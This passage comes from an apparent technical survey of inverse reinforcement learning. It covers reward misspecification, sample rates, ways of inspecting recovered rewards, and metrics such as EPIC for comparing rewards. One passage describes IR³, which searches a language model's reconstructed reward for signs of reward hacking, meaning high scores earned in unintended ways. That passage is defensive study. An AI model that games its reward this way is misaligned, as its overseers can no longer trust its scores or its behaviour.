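All of this assumes that the learner has the right model of how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. Skalse and Abate examine what happens when that model is wrong. Their learner finds a reward that reproduces the observed policy under its own model, but the expert follows a different model.

An algorithm that assumes an optimal expert tolerates no error in that assumption. An algorithm that assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert still recovers a reward with the correct optimal policies if the expert takes the best actions most often and every other action occasionally. To recover the correct ranking of all policies, it can be wrong only about β. The energy methods rely on the maximum-entropy model, which is also sure to preserve the full ranking only if nothing but the temperature is wrong. It lacks the Boltzmann model's wider tolerance because,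 as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, a maximum-entropy expert may take a worse action more often than a better one.

For example, suppose a cab driver can take a direct road, which takes 20 minutes, or a road that forks into two branches, which takes 19.7 minutes by either branch. A Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1 takes the forking road 57% of the time. A soft-optimal driver with α = 1 also values the freedom to randomise at the fork, which is worth 0.69 minutes, and so takes that road 73% of the time. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes the driver is soft-optimal, so when fitted to the Boltzmann-rational driver's choices, it estimates that the forking road takes 20.4 minutes. The recovered reward reproduces those choices exactly, but it is higher for the direct road, which is slower.

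People's departures from these models can be much larger. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared two ways of inferring a simulated person's reward, in random environments and a driving task. One used the correct model of the person's irrationality, and the other always assumed Boltzmann rationality. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality reduced accuracy far more than the type of irrationality did. In one of the paper's gridworlds, a short-sighted person who looks only four steps ahead walks to a reward at the bottom because the reward at the top is farther away than that. An algorithm that assumes foresight infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

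Learning a model of the expert along with the reward does not by itself solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a single data set cannot determine both, even if the learner prefers simple explanations.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even a small error in the assumed discount factor or dynamics can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate had supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a nearly correct reward. They measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how differently two rewards rank policies. However small the error in the discount factor or dynamics, no bound below 0.5 holds for every reward, and they consider a distance of 0.5 very large.

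The two-state example shows how this can happen. Suppose the expert's discount factor is 0.9 but the algorithm assumes 0.89. It can fit the behaviour exactly with v = 0 in A and 1,000 in B. When a learner trains on this reward with the true discount factor, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 is left over for every step that ends in B. The learner goes to B and stays there almost all the time. With v = 0 in both states, the same mistake would do no harm. The damage depends on which of the rewards that fit equally well the algorithm selects, and a penalty on large rewards would make such an extreme choice unlikely. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of allowed rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the restricted set still contains the true one.

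They also prove that small errors in the observed policy can cause large errors in the reward, because a weak preference barely affects behaviour. If the reward for staying is 0.001 higher than for switching, a soft-optimal expert with α = 1 stays 50.025% of the time. If it is 0.001 lower, the expert stays 49.975% of the time. The two rewards rank policies in opposite orders, but the behaviour is almost the same. This worst case is less of a concern when the expert has strong preferences, and more demonstrations reduce the error in the policy.

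### How quickly more demonstrations help

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove how the error in a recovered reward shrinks as the number of expert trajectories grows. They assume that episodes have a fixed length, the learner has access to the environment, and the reward is a weighted sum of known, bounded features. They also remove the ambiguity in the reward by assuming that no combination of these features amounts to potential shaping, so that the behaviour determines the weights. Without that assumption, the theorem covers only the combinations of weights that affect behaviour.

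Under these conditions, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n with high probability once n is large enough. Earlier results on recovering reward weights required the data to cover all states evenly, but this result does not. If the dynamics are deterministic and the expert is soft-optimal for some reward in the class, the squared error is of order αd/n. A lower bound shows that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

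The theorem's error measure counts errors in the weights more heavily in directions that affect behaviour more strongly. Suppose the only feature in the two-state example is whether the agent stays, and each trajectory has 10 steps. If the expert stays 80% of the time at α = 1, the true weight is 1.39, and the typical error with n trajectories is 1/√(1.6n) for large n. That is 0.08 with 100 trajectories, and halving it takes 400 trajectories. If the expert stays 99% of the time, the true weight is 4.60 and the typical error with 100 trajectories is 0.32, although the theorem's error measure gives the same accuracy in both cases. The error in the weight is larger for the second expert because the demonstrations contain few examples of leaving.

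The upper bound still holds if no reward in the class explains the expert, but with more data the estimate then approaches the best-fitting reward in the class rather than the true one. The theorem doesn't directly cover energy networks that learn their own features, and the paper contains no experiments.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that behavioural cloning, which fits a policy by maximum likelihood, is equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL restricted to rewards of the form α log π. These are the rewards with v = 0 in Cao and colleagues' formula. A cloned policy therefore gives a reward that explains the expert as well as the policy itself does. Anything more that an IRL method recovers about the expert's goal must come from the environment or from restrictions on the reward.

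## Inspecting a recovered reward: plots, saliency maps and altered inputs

Many rewards fit the same demonstrations, so a recovered reward is only one candidate. How much a picture of it reveals depends on what else could have produced that picture. This matters particularly for EBIL because the argument that its rewards are meaningful relies largely on a set of heat maps.

### EBIL's heat maps

Liu and colleagues built an environment small enough to plot in full. The state is a position between −0.5 and 10.5, the action is a movement between −1 and 1, and each episode starts at 0. The expert samples its actions from a Gaussian with a mean of 0.25 at positions below 5 and 0.75 from 5 onwards. They recorded 40 trajectories of up to 30 steps and trained four methods on them.

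Three of these are EBIL, AIRL and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the method with the unconstrained discriminator. The fourth, random expert distillation (RED), trains a network on the expert's data to reproduce the outputs of a second network with random weights, then gives a high reward wherever the first network's error is small. For each method, the researchers trained a policy until it converged and drew one heat map of the final reward and another of the policy's behaviour. The heat maps show position on the horizontal axis and action on the vertical axis, so good imitation appears as a low band up to position 5 and a higher band after it.

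| Method | Reward during policy training | Heat map of the reward | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBIL | Fixed | Follows the density of the expert's data | Close to the expert's average action, with less variation |
| GAIL | Changes with the policy | Looks meaningless | Comparable to EBIL's, after slower and less stable training |
| AIRL | Changes with the policy | Looks inverted | Good |
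| RED | Fixed | Looks meaningless | Inaccurate |

The AIRL result surprised Liu and colleagues because a learner should not imitate well if its reward is low where the expert acts. They had plotted AIRL's full learning signal, f(s,a) − log π(a|s), and they attribute the result to its entropy term. The map looked more reasonable when they plotted only f, which they describe as an approximation of the energy.

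This effect can be large. Suppose the learner's policy to the left of position 5 is a Gaussian with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.06. Then −log π is about −2 at the action 0.25 and about 215 at the action −1, so the map will look inverted unless f is at least 217 lower at −1 than at 0.25. Nothing in training pushes f down that far, because neither the expert nor the learner ever takes the action −1 and the discriminator gets no examples of it. The learner still imitates well because −log π is computed from its current policy, so the bonus for −1 would shrink if it started choosing −1 more often. But a new learner trained on a frozen copy of this map would learn to choose −1.

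Liu and colleagues also point out that AIRL does not separate the normaliser Z from f. This cannot explain the inversion, because a missing constant shifts every point on the map by the same amount.

GAIL's map has a similar explanation. Fu and colleagues note that GAIL's discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action at the optimum, which makes it unsuitable as a reward. The map should therefore show no pattern after GAIL has succeeded, and here its policy had come close to the expert. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) likewise says that GAIL matches the expert's occupancy measure without aiming to recover the true reward, and that the expert's trajectories need not be optimal under the discriminator's reward. Of the three comparisons, only the one with RED is between methods of the same kind, because RED also learns a fixed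 reward before it trains a policy. EBIL clearly does better than RED in this environment.

### What a match with the expert's density can show

EBIL's map shows that the network fitted the density of the data well, even though the method never computes Z. But it cannot show that the network recovered the expert's objective, because Liu and colleagues wrote the expert's behaviour directly as a rule, so there is no true reward to compare the map with.

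Suppose the same behaviour did come from an objective. The expert might earn 1 for reaching the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere, with a lower speed limit in the left half. A map of this true reward would be blank except at the right edge. But EBIL would be trained on the same 40 trajectories, so its reward map would show the same two bands.

The bands also differ between left and right because the expert moves more slowly on the left. If the action is the distance moved in one step, the expert needs about 20 steps to cover the first five units and about 7 to cover the rest. The data are therefore about three times as dense on the left, and an exact log-density is higher there by log 3, or 1.1. Someone who read the map as a record of what the expert wants would wrongly conclude that it prefers the left half.

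A simpler method, behavioural cloning, would produce much the same picture. A cloned policy assigns a log-probability, log π, to every action in every state, and a map of these values would show the same two bands, equally bright. Liu and colleagues left cloning out of the comparison on the grounds that it recovers no reward, but log π is a reward that explains the expert, as the identifiability results show. If a cloned policy can pass the visual test, passing it is not evidence that a method has found anything beyond the expert's behaviour.

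The type of energy also affects how to read such a map. EBIL's energy covers states and actions together, so any two points on the map are comparable as log-densities. An energy over actions alone, like the one in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, has an unknown offset in each state, so brightness on its heat map is comparable only within a column, where the state is fixed.

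### Plots from other tasks

Diwan and colleagues illustrate NEAR with a two-dimensional maze. The agent starts near the top of an L-shaped corridor and has to reach a goal at the bottom right. The expert follows the corridor rather than heading straight for the goal. At several stages of training, they plotted the reward for every position the agent could reach next from a fixed position. They did the same for adversarial motion priors (AMP), a method that rewards the learner for fooling a discriminator.

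NEAR's reward is smooth and looks the same throughout training. AMP's is uneven and keeps changing, because its discriminator learns to give low scores to whatever the policy currently does. Both differences matter for training, but they follow from how the methods work. NEAR freezes its energy network before the policy starts to learn, and the plot uses a single noise width, so the reward cannot change. Diwan and colleagues also prove that adding Gaussian noise to the data makes the energy smooth. The choice of noise width, 20 in the plot, affects only the scale of the plotted reward, since all of NEAR's widths share one network.

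The maze has no built-in reward, so the plot cannot show whether NEAR recovered one. An expert who wants to reach the goal and must go around a wall produces the same demonstrations as an expert who likes following the L-shaped path. Moving the goal or removing the wall would distinguish the two.

*Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024) presents similar evidence for DIFO, a method that combines a diffusion model with adversarial training. Its test environment, SINE, has a single state coordinate between 0 and 1. The researchers generated the expert's transitions from a formula:

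s′ = sin(6πs) + s + noise with a standard deviation of 0.05

The DIFO paper plots DIFO's reward alongside that of GAIfO, an adversarial method that also learns from states without actions. GAIfO's reward drops sharply just outside the expert's data, while DIFO's declines more gradually and so can guide a learner that is far from that data. As in EBIL's experiment, a rule generated the expert's data, and the plot is evidence that the reward is usable but not that it is faithful.

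Plotting the reward for tasks with more coordinates requires a projection. *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) projects the expert's state-action pairs onto a plane using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. It then converts each point of the plane back into a full state and action, computes its reward, and plots the result as a surface. The paper includes these plots for nine control tasks and several amounts of data to support its claim that its method's reward is smoother than GAIL's and can serve as a real reward.

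Such a plane can leave out what the expert cares about most. If a robot arm always keeps a mug upright, the mug's tilt hardly varies in the demonstrations, so the analysis discards it. The surface then shows the reward only for upright mugs and looks the same whether or not the network penalises spilling. Many points on the plane are also combinations of joint angles and velocities that the robot can never reach, so part of the surface may be irrelevant to its behaviour.

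### Simplifying a reward before plotting it

Potential shaping can make even a faithful reward look like noise, as in the earlier example of random bonuses for entering streets. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) propose simplifying the reward before anyone looks at it. They treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by potential shaping. Among the rewards equivalent to the recovered one, their method searches for the one with the lowest J, a measure of how hard a reward is to read. The search adjusts only the potential Φ, which is a table in small environments and can be a neural network in larger ones. The method works on any reward that can be evaluated, regardless of how it was learned.

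They tried two costs. The first favours sparse rewards, in which most transitions earn nothing:

J = average of |r(s,a,s′)|

The second favours smooth rewards, which change little from one step to the next:

J = average of |r at step t − r at step t + 1|

For each cost there is a variant that replaces the absolute value |x| with log(1 + |x|).

The researchers first tested the method on known rewards that they had disguised with shaping. In a 10×10 gridworld called Goal, the true reward is 1 at the top right corner and 0 elsewhere. They added shaping based on the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, or random numbers. The shaped rewards were hard to read, but after preprocessing they all looked close to the original. The method also worked in a second gridworld, Path, where the true reward is not sparse because it favours a particular diagonal route.

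Preprocessing helped less with rewards that an algorithm had learned. Jenner and Gleave trained one set with AIRL on an expert's trajectories and another on pairwise trajectory comparisons generated from the true reward. After preprocessing, the rewards learned from comparisons still looked very noisy, although the goal was somewhat easier to see. The AIRL rewards differed even more from the true reward, and no choice of potential could remove the difference.

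In theory, AIRL should learn the soft advantage, which is a shaped version of the true reward. If it had, preprocessing would have uncovered the single bright corner. Jenner and Gleave conclude that AIRL had not learned a complicated but valid shaping of the true reward. A likely reason is that the plots weight every possible transition equally, including many that the expert never makes and for which AIRL has little or no data.

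They also tested mountain car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. There are too many possible transitions to draw, so they plotted the reward over time during five episodes of expert driving. Preprocessing made rewards learned from comparisons much simpler, especially when the comparisons already reflected progress towards the goal, but some noise remained. When the researchers disguised the true reward with two simple kinds of shaping, preprocessing recovered it exactly, apart from a constant. They therefore think the remaining noise is real error in the learned rewards.

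EBIL's preference for states where the expert spends a lot of time is not potential shaping, so preprocessing would not remove it either. A reader might notice it more easily in the simplified plot.

Preprocessing cannot determine which of the equivalent rewards is the true one, however. The earlier two-state example, with an expert who stays put 80% of the time, makes this clear. All three rewards below explain this expert exactly when γ = 0.9 and α = 1:

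| Stay in A | Switch from A | Stay in B | Switch from B | Sum of absolute values | Sum of log(1 + absolute value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.39 | 0 | −1.39 | 2.77 | 1.74 |
| 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 2.77 | 1.74 |
| 0.14 | 0 | 0 | −2.63 | 2.77 | 1.42 |

The first row describes an expert who dislikes moving and the second an expert who likes staying. Both have the lowest possible sum of absolute values, so the first cost ranks them equally. The logarithmic variant gives a lower cost to the third row and to its mirror image, with A and B exchanged. A reader of the third row would think the expert strongly dislikes leaving B and doesn't mind leaving A, although it behaves identically in both states. Jenner and Gleave do not expect any single cost to capture interpretability and recommend showing people the results of several. If the results suggest different motives, as they do here, the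 reader learns that the expert's behaviour is consistent with more than one.

Another limitation they mention is that shaping can make a reward easier or harder to optimise. A learner trained on the original reward may therefore end up with a different policy from one trained on the simplified version that the person inspected.

### Saliency maps and hand-made inputs

When the input is an image, even a simplified reward is hard to plot. A saliency map instead shows which parts of a single input affect the output. Michaud and colleagues used two kinds. A gradient map shows the gradient of the reward with respect to each pixel, and so where a tiny change would change the reward. An occlusion map is made by blurring one region of the image at a time and recording how much the reward changes. The researchers used these maps to form hypotheses about what a reward network had learned, then tested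 them on handmade inputs. All of their networks learned from true reward labels, not from demonstrations alone.

Michaud and colleagues examined the gridworld reward network described earlier, which responded to the absence of a visible goal block. Its input was a pair of images, from before and after a move. The first image is needed to locate the goal, because the agent covers it in the second. But the gradients were much larger for the second image, which led Michaud and colleagues to suspect that the network had learned the wrong rule and to test for it. In one of their hand-made inputs, the agent reached one of two goals, leaving the other visible, and the output was close to 0 instead of 1.

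The network's outputs also suggest why policies trained on it still did well in the version with two goals. It gave about 0 when the agent was on a goal and slightly negative values elsewhere. Both values were wrong, but the agent still got a higher reward for reaching a goal.

The researchers ran a second test on the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest. Occlusion maps showed that the reward network relied mostly on the ball in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and mostly on the score display in Seaquest, a submarine game. This is because the two games update the score at different times. Seaquest updates it in the same frame the player earns the reward, so the network only has to detect that the digits have changed. Breakout updates it one step later, when it is no longer useful. As expected, deleting the score from the screen left the Breakout network's output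 unchanged and made the Seaquest network's output much noisier.

The researchers then trained policies with and without the score on the screen, using either the true reward or the learned one, and measured their true returns:

| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score visible | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
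| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The saliency maps correctly predicted which network's output would change, but not how the policies would perform. Removing the score should have hurt the Seaquest reward more, yet its policies did better relative to those trained on the true reward, while the Breakout policies did slightly worse. These differences could be partly due to chance, since the table doesn't report the spread between runs. Still, the results show that a reward can lose its most important input and be used to train a fairly good policy.

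Michaud and colleagues explain that saliency methods treat all changes in output as equally important. Changes in a reward's output are not equally important, since multiplying every output by 100 leaves the best policy unchanged, while a tiny change that swaps the best and second-best states can alter it completely. Saliency maps therefore highlight many differences that do not affect behaviour and can miss small ones that do.

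Gradient maps have an additional problem when applied to energies. They show the score with its sign reversed, so they indicate how an input differs from typical expert data. For the cab speeds, the gradient is 1 at 34 mph and 0 at 30 mph, the speed the drivers prefer. The map would be blank at 30 mph, and a reader might conclude that speed does not matter to the drivers. Occlusion maps are less prone to this problem because they make larger changes to the input.

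Handmade inputs avoid both problems, but only if someone thinks of the right one. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), the right alteration is to move an object. A robot arm had to learn how strongly to avoid a laptop, but in the training scene a cup stood near it. When people corrected only the robot's movements, none of the models learned that the laptop mattered. They all learned high values around the place where the laptop and the cup had originally stood. A plot of that scene alone could not reveal the mistake, because the laptop was still in its original place. The paper proposes letting people edit the scene as feedback, which separates the laptop from its original location. In an earlier test with a laptop, only one of the models, which represents the relations between objects, learned a consistent feature from both kinds of feedback.

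### Contrasting pairs of trajectories

Altering one transition at a time can miss rewards that depend on a plan of several steps, and a hand-made transition may be impossible. Wehner and colleagues therefore use the pairs of short trajectories described earlier, each containing an original stretch of behaviour and an alternative. For example, if a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, a person might guess that the reward penalises swerving.

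Since most alternatives would teach a person little, the method scores each pair on six criteria:

- The two average rewards differ by a large amount.
- The trajectories are otherwise similar.
- The pair differs from pairs the person has already seen.
- In the starting state, the policy strongly prefers some actions to others.
- The alternative earns a high reward, so a trained policy might plausibly produce it.
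- Both trajectories are short.

The researchers compared three ways of generating the pairs. The most thorough, Monte Carlo tree search, tries many continuations and expands the promising ones. The second deviates from the original for three steps and then follows the policy again. The third takes random actions. Tree search achieved the highest average quality, 1.44, compared with 1.32 for the second method and 1.10 for the third, but took about 15 seconds per pair, compared with 5.5 and 0.04.

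AIRL had learned the reward from 1,000 expert trajectories in the burning building, where the agent has to rescue seven people and reduce the fire. The neural network that stood in for a human reader learned from 800 pairs of trajectories. Each trajectory was described by 46 hand-made features, such as the average distance from an object. The network learned most from the pairs produced by the tree search and least from random pairs. Giving more weight to the difference in reward was the change most strongly associated with better predictions.

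Even so, the correlation between predicted and actual rewards was at most 0.60, so the predictions accounted for no more than 36% of the variation. Wehner and colleagues suggest several reasons, including too few examples and information lost in the features. They also found that the reward itself was noisy and gave different values to situations that looked alike. This agrees with what Jenner and Gleave saw in their AIRL rewards. A person would probably find the task harder in some respects, since few people would study 800 pairs.

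Potential shaping can also mislead a reader of such pairs. The tree search's trajectories averaged fewer than three steps. Without discounting, if two three-step trajectories end in states whose potentials differ by 30, shaping makes their average rewards differ by 10 without affecting the best policy. Simplifying the reward first, as Jenner and Gleave propose, would reduce this effect when the irrelevant part of the reward really is shaping.

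### Rewards that are readable by design

Some recent methods change the form of the reward instead of explaining a neural network afterwards. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the reward as a short Python program. The model is given examples from expert and random trajectories and writes several programs meant to give high values to the expert's states. The method scores each program with AIRL's discriminator loss, gives the language model states that a program handles badly, and prompts it to revise the program. It repeats these steps and keeps the best programs. It then trains a policy on the best one and adds the policy's trajectories to the negative examples, so the next round can correct any loopholes the policy exploits.

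When GPT-4o wrote these programs, policies trained on them reached between 77% and 97% of the return of policies trained on the true reward, on four simulated robots. The programs can therefore be used for training as well as inspected. Producing them took about 2,000 calls to the language model per task.

But a program can be easy to read and still give the wrong reason for the expert's behaviour. "Return 1 if the cab is on a street that experts use" separates expert trips from random ones very well, but like a heat map of the density, it doesn't show the driver's goal. When a program scores well on recorded data but trains a poor policy, Sapora and colleagues ask the language model to rewrite it so that the reward rises steadily along the expert's trajectories. A reader could mistake the resulting terms for things the expert values. The language model's general knowledge of tasks can also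 help identify the expert's goal, because it favours plausible goals over the many strange ones that fit the data equally well. This restricts the reward, as does AIRL's assumption that the reward depends only on the state, and it helps only if the expert's goal is typical.

Much recent work on language models examines the internals of reward models, the networks that score a model's answers. Most learn from people's choices between two answers, not from demonstrations. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which represents a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model so a person can trace each score to a few features. *SAFER* (2025) applies one to an already trained reward model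 and looks for features related to safety.

*IR³* (2026) is closer to inverse reinforcement learning. It takes a language model already trained on human feedback, reconstructs the reward that the model's behaviour implies, and searches the reconstruction for features that indicate reward hacking, meaning high scores earned in unintended ways. The paper uses a separate reward network because a reward computed from the model's own log-probabilities is hard to break into parts. Behaviour still does not determine the reward uniquely, so a suspicious feature could belong to the reconstruction and not to the reward that shaped the model. It needs a further test, such as checking whether the model's behaviour changes when the feature changes.

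*RewardExplainer* (2026) tests explanations by altering inputs. A language model explains why a reward model prefers one answer to another. The researchers then add the property it named to an answer, or remove it, and check whether the reward moves in the predicted direction. For one reward model, the explanations passed the combined test of adding and removing 48.4% of the time, compared with 35.6% for explanations by GPT-4o. Training the explainer on the outcomes of such edits improved its results. An explanation that sounds convincing but fails this test would mislead a reader.

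People may be able to read a reward function in full and still misjudge how well it will train a policy. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) reports a user study in which people had to choose the reward function that would train the better policy. When they saw only the functions, they chose correctly 65% of the time on average, and 55% of them did no better than random guessing. When they also saw a score for how well each function's ranking of trajectories agreed with human preferences, the average rose to 93%. Three participants made no mistakes with the functions alone, so some people can work out a reward's consequences by reading it, but most did much better with the score.

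## Comparing a recovered reward with a known one

In a benchmark task, the researchers wrote the true reward themselves, so they can compare a recovered reward with it numerically, without interpreting a plot or training a policy. How much the comparison shows depends on how closely the two rewards must match. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) ranks measures of an estimated reward from weak to strong. The weakest requires only that the estimate give the same best action as the true reward, and the strongest requires that it match the full set of rewards or action values. Some common checks on energies require even less than agreement on the best action.

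### Telling good behaviour from bad

EBIL's check tests whether expert trajectories have lower average energy than random ones, without using the true reward. Liu and colleagues ran it on 100 trajectories of each kind, and the expert's average was lower in every simulated control task. The test is easy to pass. On Hopper, the random policy earned a true return of 14 and the expert 1,407, so a network could pass by learning only that the expert's body stays upright. The experts in these tasks were also sub-optimal, so better policies exist, but neither set of trajectories comes from one. The check therefore cannot show whether the energy would favour or penalise such a policy.

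A harder test is whether a recovered reward can separate successful attempts at a task from poor ones. Chen and colleagues tested this on Pen, in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, and Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. They scored equal numbers of high-quality and low-quality trajectories with each recovered reward and measured how often the scores classified a trajectory correctly. Guessing would be correct half the time. The reward from Offline ML-IRL, a maximum-likelihood method that learns from recorded data, classified 66% of trajectories correctly on Pen but only 43% on Push-T.

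The difficulty of this test depends on the bad trajectories. A failure in which the robot never touches the block is easier to recognise than one in which it leaves the block slightly askew. Even a perfect score would not show how the reward ranks trajectories within each class, and a learner that already succeeds most of the time needs that ranking to improve.

### Correlation with the true reward

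Chen and colleagues also compared each recovered reward directly with the true one on six tasks: three mazes, the simulated kitchen, Pen and Push-T. They used two correlation coefficients: Pearson's, which measures how closely the two sets of values follow a straight line, and Spearman's, which compares only their rankings. For both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Method | Average Pearson (range over tasks) | Average Spearman (range over tasks) |
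|---|---|---|
| Loop-Free IRL | 0.77 (0.67–0.84) | 0.85 (0.81–0.91) |
| DIFO | 0.68 (0.53–0.83) | 0.76 (0.67–0.81) |
| AIRL | 0.66 (0.44–0.77) | 0.74 (0.63–0.86) |
| IQ-Learn | 0.53 (0.34–0.65) | 0.64 (0.51–0.74) |
| Offline ML-IRL | 0.47 (0.42–0.53) | 0.54 (0.43–0.62) |

Loop-Free IRL had the highest value on five of the six tasks by each measure. The strength of this evidence depends on which policies produced the state-action samples. Chen and colleagues state that they scored all the rewards on the same samples, but they don't specify the policies. Suppose half the samples came from an expert, with an average true reward of 1, and half from random actions, with an average of 0, and that rewards within each half have a standard deviation of 0.3. A recovered reward that outputs 1 for every expert sample and 0 for every random one would then have a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with the true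 reward, even though it gives all expert actions the same value. With expert samples alone, the same recovered reward would be constant, so it would show no correlation with the true reward.

The correlations in the table also don't match the results of the other tests. Offline ML-IRL's reward for Push-T has a Pearson correlation of 0.45 with the true reward, yet it classified trajectories less accurately than random guessing would. Loop-Free IRL's correlations were nearly the same in the smallest maze (0.83) and the largest (0.84), but policies trained on its rewards reached the goal 98% of the time in the smallest and 31% in the largest. Large mazes are harder to learn with any reward, so this gap doesn't prove that the reward for the largest maze is worse, but it does show that a correlation of 0.84 doesn't guarantee a usable reward.

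### How a correlation can mislead

Potential shaping can reverse a correlation without changing what the reward favours. Take a chain of three states, A, B and C, with true rewards of 0 for moving from A to B and 1 for moving from B to C. Without discounting, shaping with potentials of 0, 2 and 0 turns these rewards into

0 + 2 − 0 = 2 and 1 + 0 − 2 = −1

The rewards (0, 1) and (2, −1) have a correlation of −1, the worst possible value, but both sum to 1 and give the same best policy.

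The effect also appears in the earlier two-state environment, where the expert stays put 80% of the time. Two rewards that explain the expert equally well have a correlation of 0.72 over the four state-action pairs. If the value assigned to state B rises from 1 to 10, the correlation falls to 0.10. The ranking of methods in the table may therefore partly reflect which shaping each method happens to produce. AIRL's discriminator is especially vulnerable to this effect because in theory it learns the soft advantage. At the earlier junction, the soft advantage and the true reward rank the two roads in opposite orders, so even a perfect discriminator would have a correlation of −1 with the true reward.

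A high correlation can be just as misleading. Suppose a cab alternates between two streets and can choose only its lane. The short street takes 10 minutes in the left lane and 11 in the right, and the long street takes 20 and 21. The true reward is the negative of the travel time. A recovered reward that swaps the two lanes' values on each street has a correlation of 0.98 with the true reward, because both are much lower on the long street. But a learner trained on the recovered reward always takes the slower lane.

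Every trajectory in the chain has the same start and end, so correlating the totals of whole trajectories instead of single steps solves the problem there. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) show in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this method fails when starting states vary, because a large enough potential can then make any two rewards look almost identical or almost opposite.

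### EPIC: removing the shaping first

Gleave and colleagues' own method, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), removes the shaping before it computes a correlation. For each state s, let m(s) be the average reward for taking a random action and landing in a random state, and let M be the average of m over all states. EPIC replaces each reward with its canonical form:

C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γ m(s′) − m(s) − γ M

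Raising the potential of state s by 1 lowers every reward for leaving s by 1. It lowers m(s) by the same amount, so subtracting m(s) cancels the change. The term γ m(s′) does the same for the potential of the state the agent enters, and the γ M term removes the constant that remains.

To apply this to the chain, one also needs rewards for the jumps that never occur, such as from C to A. Suppose the true reward is zero for all of them and random states are equally likely:

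| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from A to B | 0 | 2 |
| Reward from B to C | 1 | −1 |
| Average reward m for leaving A, B and C | 0, 0.33, 0 | 0.67, −1, 0.67 |
| Overall average M | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Canonical form, A to B | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Canonical form, B to C | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The canonical forms agree, so their correlation is 1 instead of −1. EPIC converts this correlation into a distance:

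D = √((1 − correlation)/2)

The distance is 0 for a correlation of 1, about 0.71 for a correlation of 0, and 1 for a correlation of −1. Adding a constant to a reward, multiplying it by a positive number or applying potential shaping does not change the distance. EPIC does not use the environment's dynamics, so it treats rewards as different if they could lead to different behaviour under some dynamics. For example, two rewards in one gridworld have an EPIC distance of 0.27. They have the same best policy if moves always succeed, but different ones if the agent may slip towards a cliff.

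The correlation is an average over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and the choice affects the result. Gleave and colleagues tested this in a maze where an agent has to go around a wall. They used transitions from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture of both, then trained policies on each reward. A policy trained on the true reward earned −5.2.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return of trained policy |
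|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from true reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from trajectory comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, reward for states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, reward for states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the four learned rewards, small distances were associated with good policies, and the coverage distribution did not affect their ranking. Only the two AIRL rewards were learned from demonstrations, and they were by far the worst. The distances for the second AIRL reward correspond to correlations with the true reward between −0.20 and −0.73, so even after EPIC had removed any shaping, this learned reward tended to be higher where the true reward was lower.

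Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to defeat the method. It equals the true reward everywhere except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. A random policy rarely reaches that spot and the expert has no reason to go there, so Mirage looks almost perfect on transitions from either policy. Only transitions from the mixture reveal the flaw. This is a serious concern for energy methods because the most readily available transitions are the demonstrations, where the flaw was least visible.

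Gleave and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, the true return lost by following the best policy for the recovered reward instead of the best policy for the true one. The regret is at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward. K is the largest ratio of how often either best policy makes a transition to how often that transition appears in the coverage distribution. The bound holds in any environment where K is finite, and it guarantees that the regret approaches zero as D does, but it is weak at realistic distances. If all the true rewards are about the same size, the bound is smaller than the largest possible loss only when D is below 1/(8K). In a gridworld with 100 states and 4 actions, K can be as large as 40,000 if the coverage distribution is uniform over all conceivable transitions, and D would then have to be below about 0.000003.

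### DARD: leaving out impossible transitions

In the chain, seven of the nine transitions between states are impossible, yet EPIC's averages include them. A neural network's output for an impossible transition is arbitrary. Suppose a recovered reward matches the true one on both possible transitions but outputs 3 for the impossible transition from B back to A. Its canonical values on the two possible transitions become 0.89 and −0.78, which reverses their order. The EPIC distance is then the largest possible, even though the two rewards agree on both transitions that can happen.

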